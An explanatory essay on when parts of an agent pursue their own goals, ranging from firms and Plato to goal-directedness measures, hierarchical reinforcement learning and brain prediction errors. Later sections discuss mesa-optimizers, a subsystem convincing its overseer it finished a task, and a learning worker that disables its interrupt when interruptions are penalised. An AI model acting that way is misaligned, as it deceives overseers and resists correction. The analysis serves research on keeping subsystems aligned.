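# Subagents with their own goals inside a single agent

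## What it means for a part of an agent to have its own goal

An agent is a system that selects actions by how well they serve some end. People are the standard example, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists also use the word for animals, firms and programs. A subagent is a part of an agent whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that the part has an end and some means of choosing among actions. The idea that agents contain subagents goes back at least to Plato, and moral psychology, neuroscience, economics and artificial intelligence each have a version of it. The most contested version is that a system can start with a single set of preferences and still end up with parts that pursue something else.

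A firm's sales department shows how part of an agent might come to have its own goal. The firm's owners want profit, but they cannot listen in on every phone call, so they pay the department a commission on the value of what it sells. The department learns which customers can be won over with a free trial and which with a lunch. It pulls large orders forward into the last week of the quarter, and it sometimes grants a discount so deep that the firm loses money on the sale. The firm makes several of these loss-making sales a month, though the owners never wanted any. Assuming that the department is pursuing sales therefore predicts its next move better than assuming that it is pursuing profit.

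A preference is a ranking of options or outcomes that guides choice. A firm's owners rank outcomes by profit and its sales department ranks them by sales, and on most deals the two rankings agree. A divergence is a situation in which a part ranks the options differently from how the whole's preferences would rank them. Sales are also a subgoal, meaning an intermediate state that a planner sets as a target on the way to its final goal. An agent can have a subgoal without having a subagent. For example, someone who walks to the bus stop to get to work has no separate part whose goal is to reach the bus stop. A deliberate preference is one that a system acts on by comparing the expected results of several options, as a salesman does when he weighs a discount against a free trial, but not when he blinks. Since a firm or an animal can often do only one thing at a time, it needs an arbitrator,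 which is a mechanism that turns the demands of several parts into one action. In the firm, this may be a chief executive or a fixed rule of precedence.

### The argument in steps

The general claim behind the example runs as follows.

1. The whole has preferences over final outcomes.
2. It has limited time, information and computing power, so it cannot judge every small step by those preferences.
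3. It therefore gives its parts narrower standards, which they can apply on the spot.
4. A part that chooses its means flexibly by such a standard has a goal, in the sense of "goal" that predicts behaviour.
5. The narrower standard and the whole's preferences sometimes rank options differently.

If all five steps hold, the whole contains a part whose goal differs from the whole's, and this can happen without any mistake or rebellion. The argument applies equally to firms and to planning programs that hand work to subroutines. Step 5 is less trivial than it looks, because a narrow standard could match the whole's preferences on every option the part meets, and in a small and stable world some standards probably do. But a narrow standard is easy to apply because it leaves things out, and in a varied world some of what it leaves out will eventually matter.

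A part of an agent can have its own goal even if something else gave it that goal. The owners arranged for the department to care about sales, so a critic can say that the goal is theirs and the department merely carries it out. But where a goal came from is a separate question from what steers the part now, and we can test the latter. Suppose the owners change their minds about discounts but leave the commission as it was. The goal is still the owners' if the department's behaviour follows their new opinion, but if it follows the commission, the goal is the department's own in the only sense that matters for predicting what it will do.

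The other weak point comes just after step 5. A competent whole that notices a divergence should correct it, so why would any divergence last? Suppose a controller spends 50 dollars' worth of time checking each deal, and one deal in ten loses the firm 200 dollars. Checking every deal would cost 50 dollars per deal and save only 20. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore leave the department alone, because correction would use up the effort that delegation saved.

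But if the firm is right to tolerate the bad deals, the critic can redescribe it as a single agent following a cheap rule of thumb. On the original numbers, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour if the share of bad deals rises to one in three, so that an unchecked deal loses about 67 dollars on average and checking is worth its cost. A single agent drops its rule of thumb once it learns of the change. A firm that contains a subagent keeps making bad deals until somebody changes the department's commission, and the department may try to prevent that.

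### Thermostats, reflexes and planners

Three conditions follow from the argument, and they apply to any candidate for a subagent, whether the larger system is a brain, a committee or a program:

- the part has its own standard of success;
- it varies its means to meet that standard;
- it keeps to the standard when this harms the whole.

A thermostat has a standard of sorts, the temperature on its dial, and it keeps applying that standard even as the household runs out of heating oil. But it cannot switch to another means when its usual one fails. If someone rewires the boiler so that the "on" signal cools the room, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the room freezes. A blink reflex has even less of a goal, because it contains no standard for whether the eye came to harm. It closes the eye when something comes near, even if a doctor is trying to put in drops that the eye needs.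 Evolution explains why the reflex exists, and stimulus and response are enough to describe everything it does.

A haulage company might use a program that finds delivery routes and scores them by driving time. If a road closes, the program finds another, and if the bridge closes, it tries the ferry. It clearly has a standard and varies its means of meeting it. Whether it keeps to that standard at the company's expense depends on how the engineers built it. If it sends lorries over a toll bridge that costs more than the saved minutes are worth, it meets all three conditions for having its own goal. If it weighs the toll against the minutes as the company would, its standard is actually the company's profit, and it would be a mistake to call it a subagent with a different goal.

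### Plato's thirsty man and Minsky's builder

Plato gave the earliest surviving argument of this kind in Book IV of the *Republic*. Socrates argues from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. He points to people who are thirsty and refuse to drink. Something in them pulls towards the water and something holds them back, so by the principle these must be two things. He assigns the pull to appetite and the restraint to reason, and later adds a third part, spirit, which gets angry on reason's behalf.

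The argument so far doesn't show that any part of the man has its own goal. A man who wants water but suspects that the well is foul may have one reason to drink and another not to, and weigh them as a single agent. Plato also says, though many summaries omit it, that thirst is for drink, not for good or wholesome drink. This gives appetite a narrower standard than the man's, which is the first of the three conditions. The *Republic* doesn't show whether thirst by itself can look for new ways to get the water.

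Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the idea to much simpler parts of the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his running example, a child plays with blocks. An agent called Builder puts up towers by calling on lesser agents that find a block, grasp it and place it, while another agent, Wrecker, is satisfied when the tower falls. Both compete with the agents for eating and sleeping. None of these agents is clever, and Minsky argues that cleverness comes from the way they are organised. *The Self* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter for a later book, describes the mind as an assembly of parts whose conflicts "sometimes can only be resolved by turning off some participants". It also describes sub-personalities, such as a business self that leans towards the profitable option and a social self that leans towards the one that pleases friends. Builder is a better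 candidate for a subagent than these sub-personalities, which share most of a person's skills and common knowledge and so seem more like settings of one machine than separate parts.

Minsky's chapter also quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who joked that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, "and, by God, it had better be Me". Most people find it hard to give up the feeling that a single Self is in charge. Minsky thought this feeling was harmful because someone who explains seeing, remembering and deciding as things the Self does has stopped asking how any of them work.

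### Little men in the head

Step 4 of the argument used "goal" in a sense that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behaviour. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its design, assuming the program works as intended, or by supposing that it wants to win, knows the rules and will play a good move. Dennett called the third method the intentional stance, and it is the only practical one for most people facing a chess computer. He also claimed, more controversially, that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way.

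A part of an agent can pass that test, since the test doesn't require a certain size or a whole animal. Dennett was more generous than the three conditions. He included the thermostat at the very bottom of the scale, as a system to which one can ascribe a couple of simple beliefs and a desire about the temperature. Requiring a system to pursue its goal by varied means excludes the thermostat, but leaves the boundary somewhat vague.

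An old difficulty with explaining a mind by smaller agents is that the smaller agents need explaining too. *Homunculus Fallacy*, by abramdemski, illustrates this with an account of vision in which the eye records an image, nerves carry it inward, and the rest of the brain "sees" it. That account leaves seeing as mysterious as before. If a little man in the head does the seeing, a smaller man must sit in his head, and so on without end. Dennett's answer was to accept the little men but make each level of them stupider than the one above. A mind that plans a journey consists of parts that can only compare two routes, those consist of parts that can only add distances, and at the bottom are parts that flip when two inputs are on. The regress stops there because a machine can do what those parts do.

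A subagent helps explain an agent's behavior only if it is simpler than the whole agent. Attributing procrastination to an inner procrastinator with all the person's cunning and foresight explains nothing. A firm's sales department easily meets this condition, since it can sell without knowing how to run the firm.

### Can anything less than a person want something?

The example of the firm makes the claim look easier to defend than it is, because a firm's departments are made of people, who clearly want things. Brain circuits and subroutines are not made of people. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that it is a mistake to speak of such parts as wanting, deciding or believing. They called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. *Homunculi, the mereological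 fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) summarizes the fallacy as taking psychological words that make sense only for a whole animal and applying them to its parts. We judge that a dog wants its dinner from what it does, such as whining, pawing at the cupboard and eating. A region of the dog's brain does none of this, so on this view it is senseless, rather than false, to say that the region wants dinner.

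No experiment could refute Bennett and Hacker, and they would agree. In their later *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they describe their contribution as clarifying the concepts that scientists use, not as a rival empirical theory. If they are right, step 4 fails regardless of what studies of the brain find.

In his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, Dennett (2007) concedes that belief, desire and pain in the full sense belong to persons, and that ascribing them to a piece of brain would be a fallacy. He ascribes weaker versions to the parts, weaker still at each level down, and thinks we can only find out whether such talk is useful by trying it. He also agrees, as Metapsychology's *Neuroscience and Philosophy* reports, that a successful neuroscience has to examine its own language carefully. The two sides therefore agree more about the need for caution than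 their tone suggests. They disagree about whether scientists who find a new use for a word such as "wants" can help settle its meaning, or only the people who already use it about one another.

Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, thinks that Dennett gave away too much. On the view she calls literalism, a biologist who writes that a fly decides or that a neuron prefers one stimulus to another is using the verb in its ordinary sense. Her chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know of it have not accepted it. Her book *Pieces of Mind* attacks the assumption behind Dennett's army of idiots, that mental vocabulary must give way to mechanical vocabulary at lower levels. Her paper *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* denies that positing the same capacity at a lower level is a fallacy, and calls the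 modern homunculi idle posits. Her argument has some merit. An explanation fails if its chain of deciders never ends, but when a board decides because its members decide, the chain ends after one link.

*Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) questions whether the supposed fallacy concerns parts and wholes at all, since brains are parts of human bodies but not clearly parts of persons. This affects the explanation of the mistake more than the conclusion that there is one, because the essay also presents the principle that words that get their meaning from describing whole persons do not keep that meaning when applied to parts of bodies.

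Bennett and Hacker's objection weakens the step-by-step argument only a little. Wherever the argument says that a part "wants" something, we can say instead that it "selects actions by standard S, and finds new actions when the old ones stop meeting S". This changes none of the predictions about the department and none of the three conditions. But the objection does stop us from inferring that the part cares how things turn out, or feels anything, which would need a separate argument about consciousness.

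### Measuring how well a goal predicts

"Predicts well" is vague, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. MEG measures how much it helps, in predicting what the mouse does, to suppose that the mouse is after cheese.

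The calculation compares two predictors. One knows nothing and gives each direction a probability of one half. The other assumes that the mouse values cheese at +1 and no cheese at −1, and may assume any level of competence in getting it. For each level of competence it uses the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so as to assume nothing more than it must. In a single choice this behaviour has the form

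$$\pi(d \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]),$$

where s is the situation, d the action, U the utility and β a dial for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at infinite β it never errs. For this mouse the best setting is β = log 2, which puts a probability of 0.8 on the cheese side. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that this predictor gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for the ignorant predictor:

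$$\text{MEG} = (0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

The definition works for any decision variable in a causal model, so it applies to a department as well as a mouse. Suppose that a sales department can offer each customer either a price cut or quick delivery, and that each customer buys only if offered the one she wants. The firm earns a dollar on a sale with quick delivery and loses a dollar on a sale at the cut price. Four customers in five want quick delivery, and the department always knows which offer will sell and makes it. It scores 0.69 on the hypothesis that it aims at sales and 0.19 on the hypothesis that it aims at profit, by the same arithmetic as for the mouse. If every customer wants quick delivery,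 both hypotheses score 0.69 and an observer cannot distinguish them by watching the department. The observer needs cases where the two goals rank outcomes differently, which is why the definition must keep the condition about harm to the whole.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions can affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, the system will score at least as high on goals about the nearer variable as on goals about the distant one. They call the nearer goals pseudo-terminal, because from outside they look like ends in themselves. A high score for sales is therefore weak evidence that sales are the department's final goal, since it may be pursuing profit and have no way to increase it except by selling.

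Their small experiments also showed that fit alone can suggest a narrow goal when the behaviour came from efficiently pursuing a broad one. In a grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. As the goal became easier to reach, the score for the true reward fell, because success was more likely to happen by chance. The score for the best-fitting goal of any kind stayed higher, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal covering only those squares described it better than the reward it was optimal for.

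MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The score depends heavily on which variables the observer picks, and it can change when the circumstances do. Any deterministic system also scores as maximally directed towards its own actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further, concluding that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, only a fit between a formal model and the thing it models. If all paths lead a mouse into a black hole, an observer can't tell whether it is pursuing the black hole or strolling about. It can also be unclear whether the mouse wants cheese in general, this particular cheese, or cheese now. Similarly, whether the department is after sales or commission becomes clear only when the owners change the commission. The paper also considers two mice that respond to each other. The causal model then contains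 loops, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is the paper's most awkward point for subagents, because parts of one agent influence each other all the time.

Their conclusion is probably too strong for the present purpose. Even if no one can say how goal-directed the department is in absolute terms, we can still compare two hypotheses about the same choices in the same model, and the figures of 0.69 and 0.19 clearly favour one of them.

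Later work has tried to repair the measure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it was given, and reports that most of the models tested fell short of full use. By this standard, a part of an agent can have weak capabilities and still be strongly goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a system's internals as well as its behaviour, on the grounds that behaviour alone pins down a goal only under strong assumptions, including that the system maximises utility perfectly and that the observer can see everything and design new environments at will.

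*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is the extension closest to the question of parts and wholes. It analyses a common design in reinforcement learning (learning what to do from a numerical reward signal), in which an actor picks the actions that a critic rates highly and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. The two together maximise reward, though neither part does so on its own, and the paper proves that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a faithful simplification of the model with two. So a description with one agent and a description with several can both be correct, at different levels of detail. The simplification would fail if the critic were badly trained, because the actor would then pick actions that the critic wrongly rates highly.

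Any system can be described as an agent that maximises a constant, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its rule of behaviour changes when the workings of the rest of the system change. The thermostat with the rewired boiler fails this test. They then simulated five countries and 1,000 citizens voting on pollution levels, and tested how well they could predict each country by treating it as a single agent when its citizens' preferences shifted. Whether the same citizens made up an agent depended on the voting rules. Compared with a baseline that ignored the shifts, treating the country as an agent cut the error by 95.0 per cent under a scheme that charges voters for their effect on others, and by 88.6 per cent when the median voter decided. When a randomly chosen citizen dictated the result, it did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline.

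A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony, where the goal of building a mound predicts what the colony does but is useless for predicting what a single termite does. The goals of the parts can't be inferred from the goal of the whole, or vice versa.

It is also not enough to find a set of subagents that adds up to the observed behaviour, because there always is one. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where more probable outcomes are more preferred. They combine agents by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of the agent's weight, and rescaling. They prove that any agent with a positive probability for every outcome can be split into any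 number of distinct subagents. For example, a creature that eats, sleeps and plays with probability one third each is the exact combination, with equal weights, of a glutton (50, 25 and 25 per cent) and an ascetic (20, 40 and 40). Countless other pairs give the same result. As Lee and colleagues point out, such components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit in a trained network. The glutton is a subagent only if the creature contains a mechanism that favours eating and that one could find and tamper with separately. The sales department is easy to tamper with separately, because its commission can be changed while the rest of the firm is left alone.

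## A planning program whose parts succeed while the whole does badly

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The aims of its parts are easier to identify than those of a sales department or a brain region, because the programmer wrote down a standard for each part.

Planners split tasks because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. A robot that can move in four directions has about a million possible paths of ten steps (4¹⁰) and about a trillion of twenty. If it picks a halfway point and plans each half separately, it has only about two million paths to consider. Even if it tries a hundred halfway points, it considers about five thousand times fewer paths than if it planned all twenty steps at once. People plan in a similar way. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that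 nobody plans a visit to a friend one footstep at a time. We decide to put on our shoes and catch the bus, and work out the small movements later.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning applies this to programs that learn by trial and error. In ordinary, or "flat", reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a long task has to be traced back through every step before the program can learn which early moves were good. In the hierarchical version, an upper level sets subgoals and lower levels learn to reach them. Because a lower level needs its own measure of success, it gets a pseudo-reward for reaching its subgoal, separate from the reward the whole program receives. If the subgoal is to get a robot to a doorway, the lower level's score goes up when the robot gets there, even if the whole program gains nothing.

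### Managers that reward obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built an early system of this kind, modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the manager below it and rewards or punishes the results, and only the lowest level acts in the world. A "manager" is a table of learned scores that rates each possible order given the robot's position and the command from above.

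Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, a manager rewards its subordinate for carrying out an order, whether or not this helps the levels above. If the manager orders a move south when the whole system's goal is to the east, the subordinate earns a reward for going south but none for going east, even if it reaches the goal that way.

A manager that has only begun to learn gives mostly bad orders. If its subordinate's reward depended on the final result, the subordinate would learn very little from carrying them out. Reward hiding instead rewards the subordinate for following orders, so the lower levels can become good at moving around before any level has found the goal. Dayan and Hinton also hide information. A subordinate doesn't know what task its manager received from above, and a manager doesn't know how its subordinate's own subordinates did the work.

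Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, divided into quarters, quarters of quarters and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. The feudal system started more slowly than a flat learner because it wasted moves on impossible orders and on searching in the wrong places. It then overtook the flat learner, and the same happened after they moved the goal. They warn that they put little effort into tuning the learning settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

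The trained system still made some poor moves, such as going north from one square beside a barrier when south was better. Dayan and Hinton blame this error on how they divided the maze. They concede that a subordinate could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, if it knew what the manager had been told to achieve. But if every subordinate knew this, each would face a problem as large as the original one, and the hierarchy would be pointless.

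Reward hiding gives the lower levels their own standard of success. It also limits the damage, because a manager is punished when its orders don't help its own superior, so it learns to give better ones. Most of the disagreement should therefore fade with training, and the rest comes from the coarse map that the upper levels use.

### The near door and the far door

A part can also go wrong when it shares the whole's preferences. Suppose a robot has to cross a room and reach a goal beyond it in as few steps as possible. The room has a near door, 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, and a far door, 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. The program gives the job of leaving the room to one part, the worker, and a different part takes over at the door.

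| | Near door | Far door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from the door to the goal | 10 | 4 |
| Total steps | 13 | 9 |
| Worker's score if both doors count equally | −3 | −5 |
| Worker's score if each door carries its remaining cost | −13 | −9 |

The worker takes the near door because −3 is better than −5. The second part then takes the shortest path from there to the goal. Both parts did their jobs perfectly, but the robot walked 13 steps when it could have walked 9.

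The example is a variant of one by Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ is his method for dividing a learning problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones. The programmer decides what the subtasks are, when each one ends and how good each possible ending is, and the program learns how to carry them out. Dietterich distinguishes two ways in which the result can be optimal:

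- A program is recursively optimal if each part does the best it can on its own subtask, given how the parts below it behave.
- A program is hierarchically optimal if the whole earns as much reward as any program with that hierarchy could.

The robot that takes the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Even a hierarchically optimal program may not behave as well as possible, because the hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour.

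In Dietterich's definition, a part maximises the sum of the original reward and its pseudo-reward, so the worker is penalised for steps just as the whole is. It chooses the near door because reaching it takes fewer steps. It ranks the doors differently from the whole only because its score excludes anything that happens after it reaches the door.

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, make this easy to see by splitting the value of an action into three terms:

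$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e.$$

Here $Q_r$ is the reward during the action, $Q_c$ is the reward from then until the subtask ends, and $Q_e$ is the reward after that. A first step towards the near door is worth −1 − 2 − 10 = −13, and a first step towards the far door is worth −1 − 4 − 4 = −9. In MAXQ, the worker uses only the first two terms, which add up to −3 for the near door and −5 for the far door.

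Marthi and colleagues also show the mistake in a trained program. Their simulated taxi worked in a 6-by-6 grid with two passengers waiting at a time, some more generous than others. The version that ignored $Q_e$ learned to accept generous passengers going to remote places slightly too often. The part that served a passenger finished at the drop-off, so its score didn't include the time the taxi would need to reach its next passenger.

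Parts can also undo each other's work. Dietterich imagines that the robot in his two-room maze can walk back through the doors, and that the part in charge of the second room finishes when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, leaving is the quickest way to finish. So one part takes the robot into the second room and the other takes it back into the first. This can repeat forever, with each part succeeding every time and the robot never reaching the goal.

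### What it costs to correct the worker

Dietterich's remedy is to credit each door with the value of what lies beyond it. In our example, the near door gets −10 and the far door gets −4. The worker now compares −13 with −9 and takes the far door. The credits needn't be exact. The far door takes the worker 2 extra steps to reach, so any credits that favour it by more than 2 will change the choice.

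But something has to work out the credits, and they depend on where the goal is. If the goal moves to just outside the near door, the old credits send the robot the wrong way. The worker then needs a new set of credits or knowledge of the goal's position, which it could previously ignore. Suppose the room has 25 squares and the goal could be in any of 40 places. A worker that only has to get out needs to learn one best move for each square, 25 in all. One that takes the goal into account may need to learn 25 × 40 = 1,000.

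Dietterich's taxi problem has a 5-by-5 grid, one passenger and four places where the taxi can pick her up or drop her off. A flat learner has to store 3,000 values for this problem, while MAXQ needs only 632. This is because the part that drives to a given place doesn't need to track whether the passenger is on board, and the same part can drive the taxi to both the pick-up point and the destination. Dietterich accepts that recursively optimal programs may do much worse than hierarchically optimal ones, as with the worker that leaves by the nearest door, because they can learn a subtask once and use it everywhere.

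The split does no harm if a subtask can end in only one way, because $Q_e$ is then the same whatever the worker does. Dietterich thinks earlier researchers missed the problem because they had studied only subtasks of this kind. But Marthi and colleagues note that the problem returns if the taxi has a fuel gauge, because two routes to the same corner can then leave it with different amounts of fuel.

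They also found a way to give the worker only part of the upper level's knowledge. The upper level passes down a value for each way the subtask might end, and these values need to cover only those features of the world that the upper level cares about and the worker can affect. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares needn't think about the stock market when choosing a street, because the choice won't affect the market.

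In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008), a parent instead gives its child extra reward for finishing in a state that is worth more to the parent than the worst alternative. In the two-door example, the near door would earn no extra reward and the far door would earn 6, since it saves 6 steps later. The worker would compare −3 with −5 + 6 = 1 and choose the far door, without needing information about why that door was worth more.

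Schultink and colleagues tested the idea in a two-room maze where the robot could refuel only in the first room. The recursively optimal program left by the nearer door without refuelling, ran out of fuel and scored −50, while the hierarchically optimal one scored 3. Their system learned the better behaviour in this experiment, though they have not proved that it always will. On a larger taxi problem with fuel, it learned more slowly than MAXQ and did not end up significantly better, probably because the recursively and hierarchically optimal programs hardly differ there.

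With payments, a worker doesn't need to know the reason for a preference, but it still needs to know the facts that the preference depends on. A worker that can't read the fuel gauge can't respond to a payment for leaving with a full tank, and Schultink and colleagues say that their system would then make the same mistake as MAXQ.

### Dropping a subgoal that no longer helps

The worker's choice of door was a mistake from the start, but a subgoal can also start out good and become bad. Suppose the goal is 4 steps beyond the near door and 10 beyond the far one, so the upper level rightly sends the robot to the near door. After the robot takes two steps, the ceiling falls in beyond that door, and the detour from there to the goal is 20 steps. The robot is now 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one, so reaching the goal would take 21 more steps through the near door, compared with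 17 through the far one.

A planner that treats the near door only as a means abandons it at this point. Basic MAXQ doesn't, because each part keeps control until its subtask ends. Dietterich describes another version that chooses again from the top of the hierarchy after every step. In one of his test problems, this shortened the trained program's journeys by about one action on average. This version needs more training because its upper levels must estimate values for many more situations, including those halfway through a subtask.

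It also helps only if the upper level has an alternative to choose. If its only order is "leave the room", it will repeat that order at every step and the worker will keep heading for whichever door is closer. With separate orders for the two doors, the upper level could have sent the robot to the right one from the start.

A part that carries on because nothing interrupts it is different from a part that works to avoid interruption. A discussion that began in 2026 describes this as the difference between managed and unmanaged agency. A managed part works within limits set by another part, its manager, which can stop it or change its target. An unmanaged part has no such manager and may defend its target against change. There are many degrees in between. The maze workers are all heavily managed, if only because none of their actions can affect whether they keep control.

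Whether a worker would use such an action depends on how the programmer scores interruptions. Dietterich suggests a penalty, such as −100, for finishing a subtask anywhere other than its goal. Suppose that an interruption counts as finishing in the wrong place, and that the worker can use one step to disable the interrupt. A learning worker would learn to do so if interruptions happened more than about once in a hundred runs. If an interruption instead scored zero, the same as reaching a door, the worker would do better if interrupted, because it would avoid the remaining steps. Each worker is only maximising its score and has no general desire to survive.

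A manager that controls its parts closely may have to rule out many useful options to keep a part away from a few dangerous ones, much as an employee who needs approval for every email gets less done. The suggested alternative is to select parts that favour honesty and accept correction, so that the manager can trust them with little supervision. This makes little sense for a worker that can only find doors. It is plausible for parts as sophisticated as people, but so far it rests on informal observation and analogy.

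### Keeping the parts on the whole's side

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the general problem of building a unified agent whose subsystems don't work against it or each other. In one example, an agent that wants to save the world needs money, so it creates a subagent that cares only about making money. The subagent may then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. In a milder example, an agent that builds houses shouldn't create a part that cares only about stairs.

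They want a subgoal to "point back" to the main goal, so that the part cares about stairs only as stairs in a house. But a part that fully understood what makes a good house would be a second house-builder inside the first, and the agent would have saved no effort by creating it. The two-door maze presents the same difficulty, since the worker could choose the right door only by taking on some of the upper level's problem.

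The whole system also has to check whether its parts have done what it asked. Demski and Garrabrant worry that telling a subsystem to do something may, in effect, tell it to convince the wider system that it has done it. This problem hardly arises in Dayan and Hinton's maze, because a manager can see which region the robot is in and the robot cannot fake its position. It is serious for any manager that has to rely on its subordinates' reports.

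Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may not be very hard for parts that people design by hand. The two-door example supports this view, since we could find the error and fix it with two numbers. They expect more trouble from parts that nobody designed. Once an agent has split a problem as far as it knows how, it has to search for solutions by trial and error, and a rich enough search may find a solution that itself pursues a goal, which they call a mesa-optimizer. A search for good pizza, for example, may find one that pursues kneading dough, because that worked well in the cases the search happened to check. In Dietterich's work, the programmer designed the hierarchy, though Dietterich hoped that later research would automate the design. Later neural-network versions of feudal learning let the upper level generate its own goals for the level below. When a program invents its own subgoals,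 nobody has a list of them to assign the right credits to, as we had with the two doors.

Their account informally surveys open problems and reports no experiments. They are careful not to take the language of subagents too far. In one design they discuss, one subsystem forms beliefs and another chooses actions, but they admit that treating these as separate agents with their own goals "is not particularly realistic".

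In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) place the same requirement in a wider theory of control. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their conditions is that the goals of subsystems align sufficiently with higher-level goals (vertical alignment) and with one another (horizontal alignment). They think this matters just as much when a single entity runs all the subsystems. The worker that takes the near door lacks vertical alignment. The two parts that send the robot back and forth between rooms also lack horizontal alignment, since each one's success undoes the other's.

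"Sufficiently" is the right word. Using the near door adds 4 steps to the robot's route, and a designer who can use the same worker in a hundred different buildings may reasonably accept that. But nobody could accept the robot that walks back and forth forever, even though the standards for its parts are just as simple and look just as sensible. The size of the mistake depends more on the building than on the worker.

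### An assigned target or a goal of its own

A critic can object that the worker, like the sales department, merely carries out a goal somebody assigned to it. The same test answers the objection in both cases. If we move the goal but leave the pseudo-rewards alone, the worker's route stays the same. If we instead leave the goal where it is and give the far door 3 extra points, the worker learns to use that door.

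The program contains all the information it needs to choose the right door, but the worker chooses without it. While learning, the program tried both doors, and the part that handles the second stretch recorded that it takes 10 steps from one and 4 from the other. This answers a better objection, that the whole program is a single agent that takes the near door because it doesn't know what lies beyond the doors. A critic could still call the program one agent that forgets the rest of the building whenever it is in the first room. That would predict the robot's behaviour, but only because it is another description of the worker.

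The objection is stronger against the condition that a subagent must vary its means. Suppose we stop the worker from learning any more and then brick up the near door. The worker has a fixed table that pairs each square with a move, so it will walk to the bricks and keep bumping into them, much as the thermostat with the rewired boiler kept sending its "on" signal. It can recover if we push it off course, since the table covers every square, but it can't find a new way out.

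If we leave learning switched on, every bump wastes a step, which lowers the score for walking into the bricks. The scores of the nearby squares fall too, until turning round scores higher and the worker heads for the far door. The worker now has a standard, finds new means when the old ones fail, and keeps choosing the nearest open door even when this is bad for the robot. So it qualifies as a subagent while it is learning, but only marginally, if at all, once its table is fixed.

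## How the human brain tracks subgoals

Neuroscientists have looked for a by-product of pseudo-reward in recordings of brain activity, because they can't look up a brain's pseudo-rewards the way they could look up a maze program's in its code. Watching people isn't enough either, because in most tasks a flat learner could make exactly the same moves as a hierarchical one.

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person receives or now expects and the reward they expected before. For example, a commuter has a negative prediction error when she hears that her train is running late, even before she has lost any time. Activity in several brain regions changes with these errors, and the prevailing view is that brief bursts and dips of dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal them. If the brain also rewards progress towards subgoals, it should produce prediction errors about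 a subgoal even when the prospects for the final goal haven't changed.

### A package that jumps

*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) used a video game in which the player steers a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials, a tone sounds before the truck reaches the package, and the package jumps to a new position. The jump can change the distance to the package, which is the subgoal, without changing the length of the whole trip. The positions that keep the trip the same length form an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci.

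Suppose the truck is 4 steps from the package and the package is 6 steps from the house. In the model that Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues used, a reward of 1 that is n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ. Delivery is 10 steps away, so it is worth 0.35, and the pseudo-reward for reaching the package is worth 0.66. The package then jumps to a point 7 steps from the truck and 3 from the house. Delivery is still 10 steps away, so a brain that tracked only the final goal would register no error. But the pseudo-reward is now worth only 0.48, so a brain that also tracked the package would register an error of −0.18.

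| Where the package lands | Steps to package | Steps from package to house | Error about the delivery | Error about the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther from the truck, same total | 7 | 3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Nearer to the truck, same total | 2 | 8 | 0 | +0.15 |
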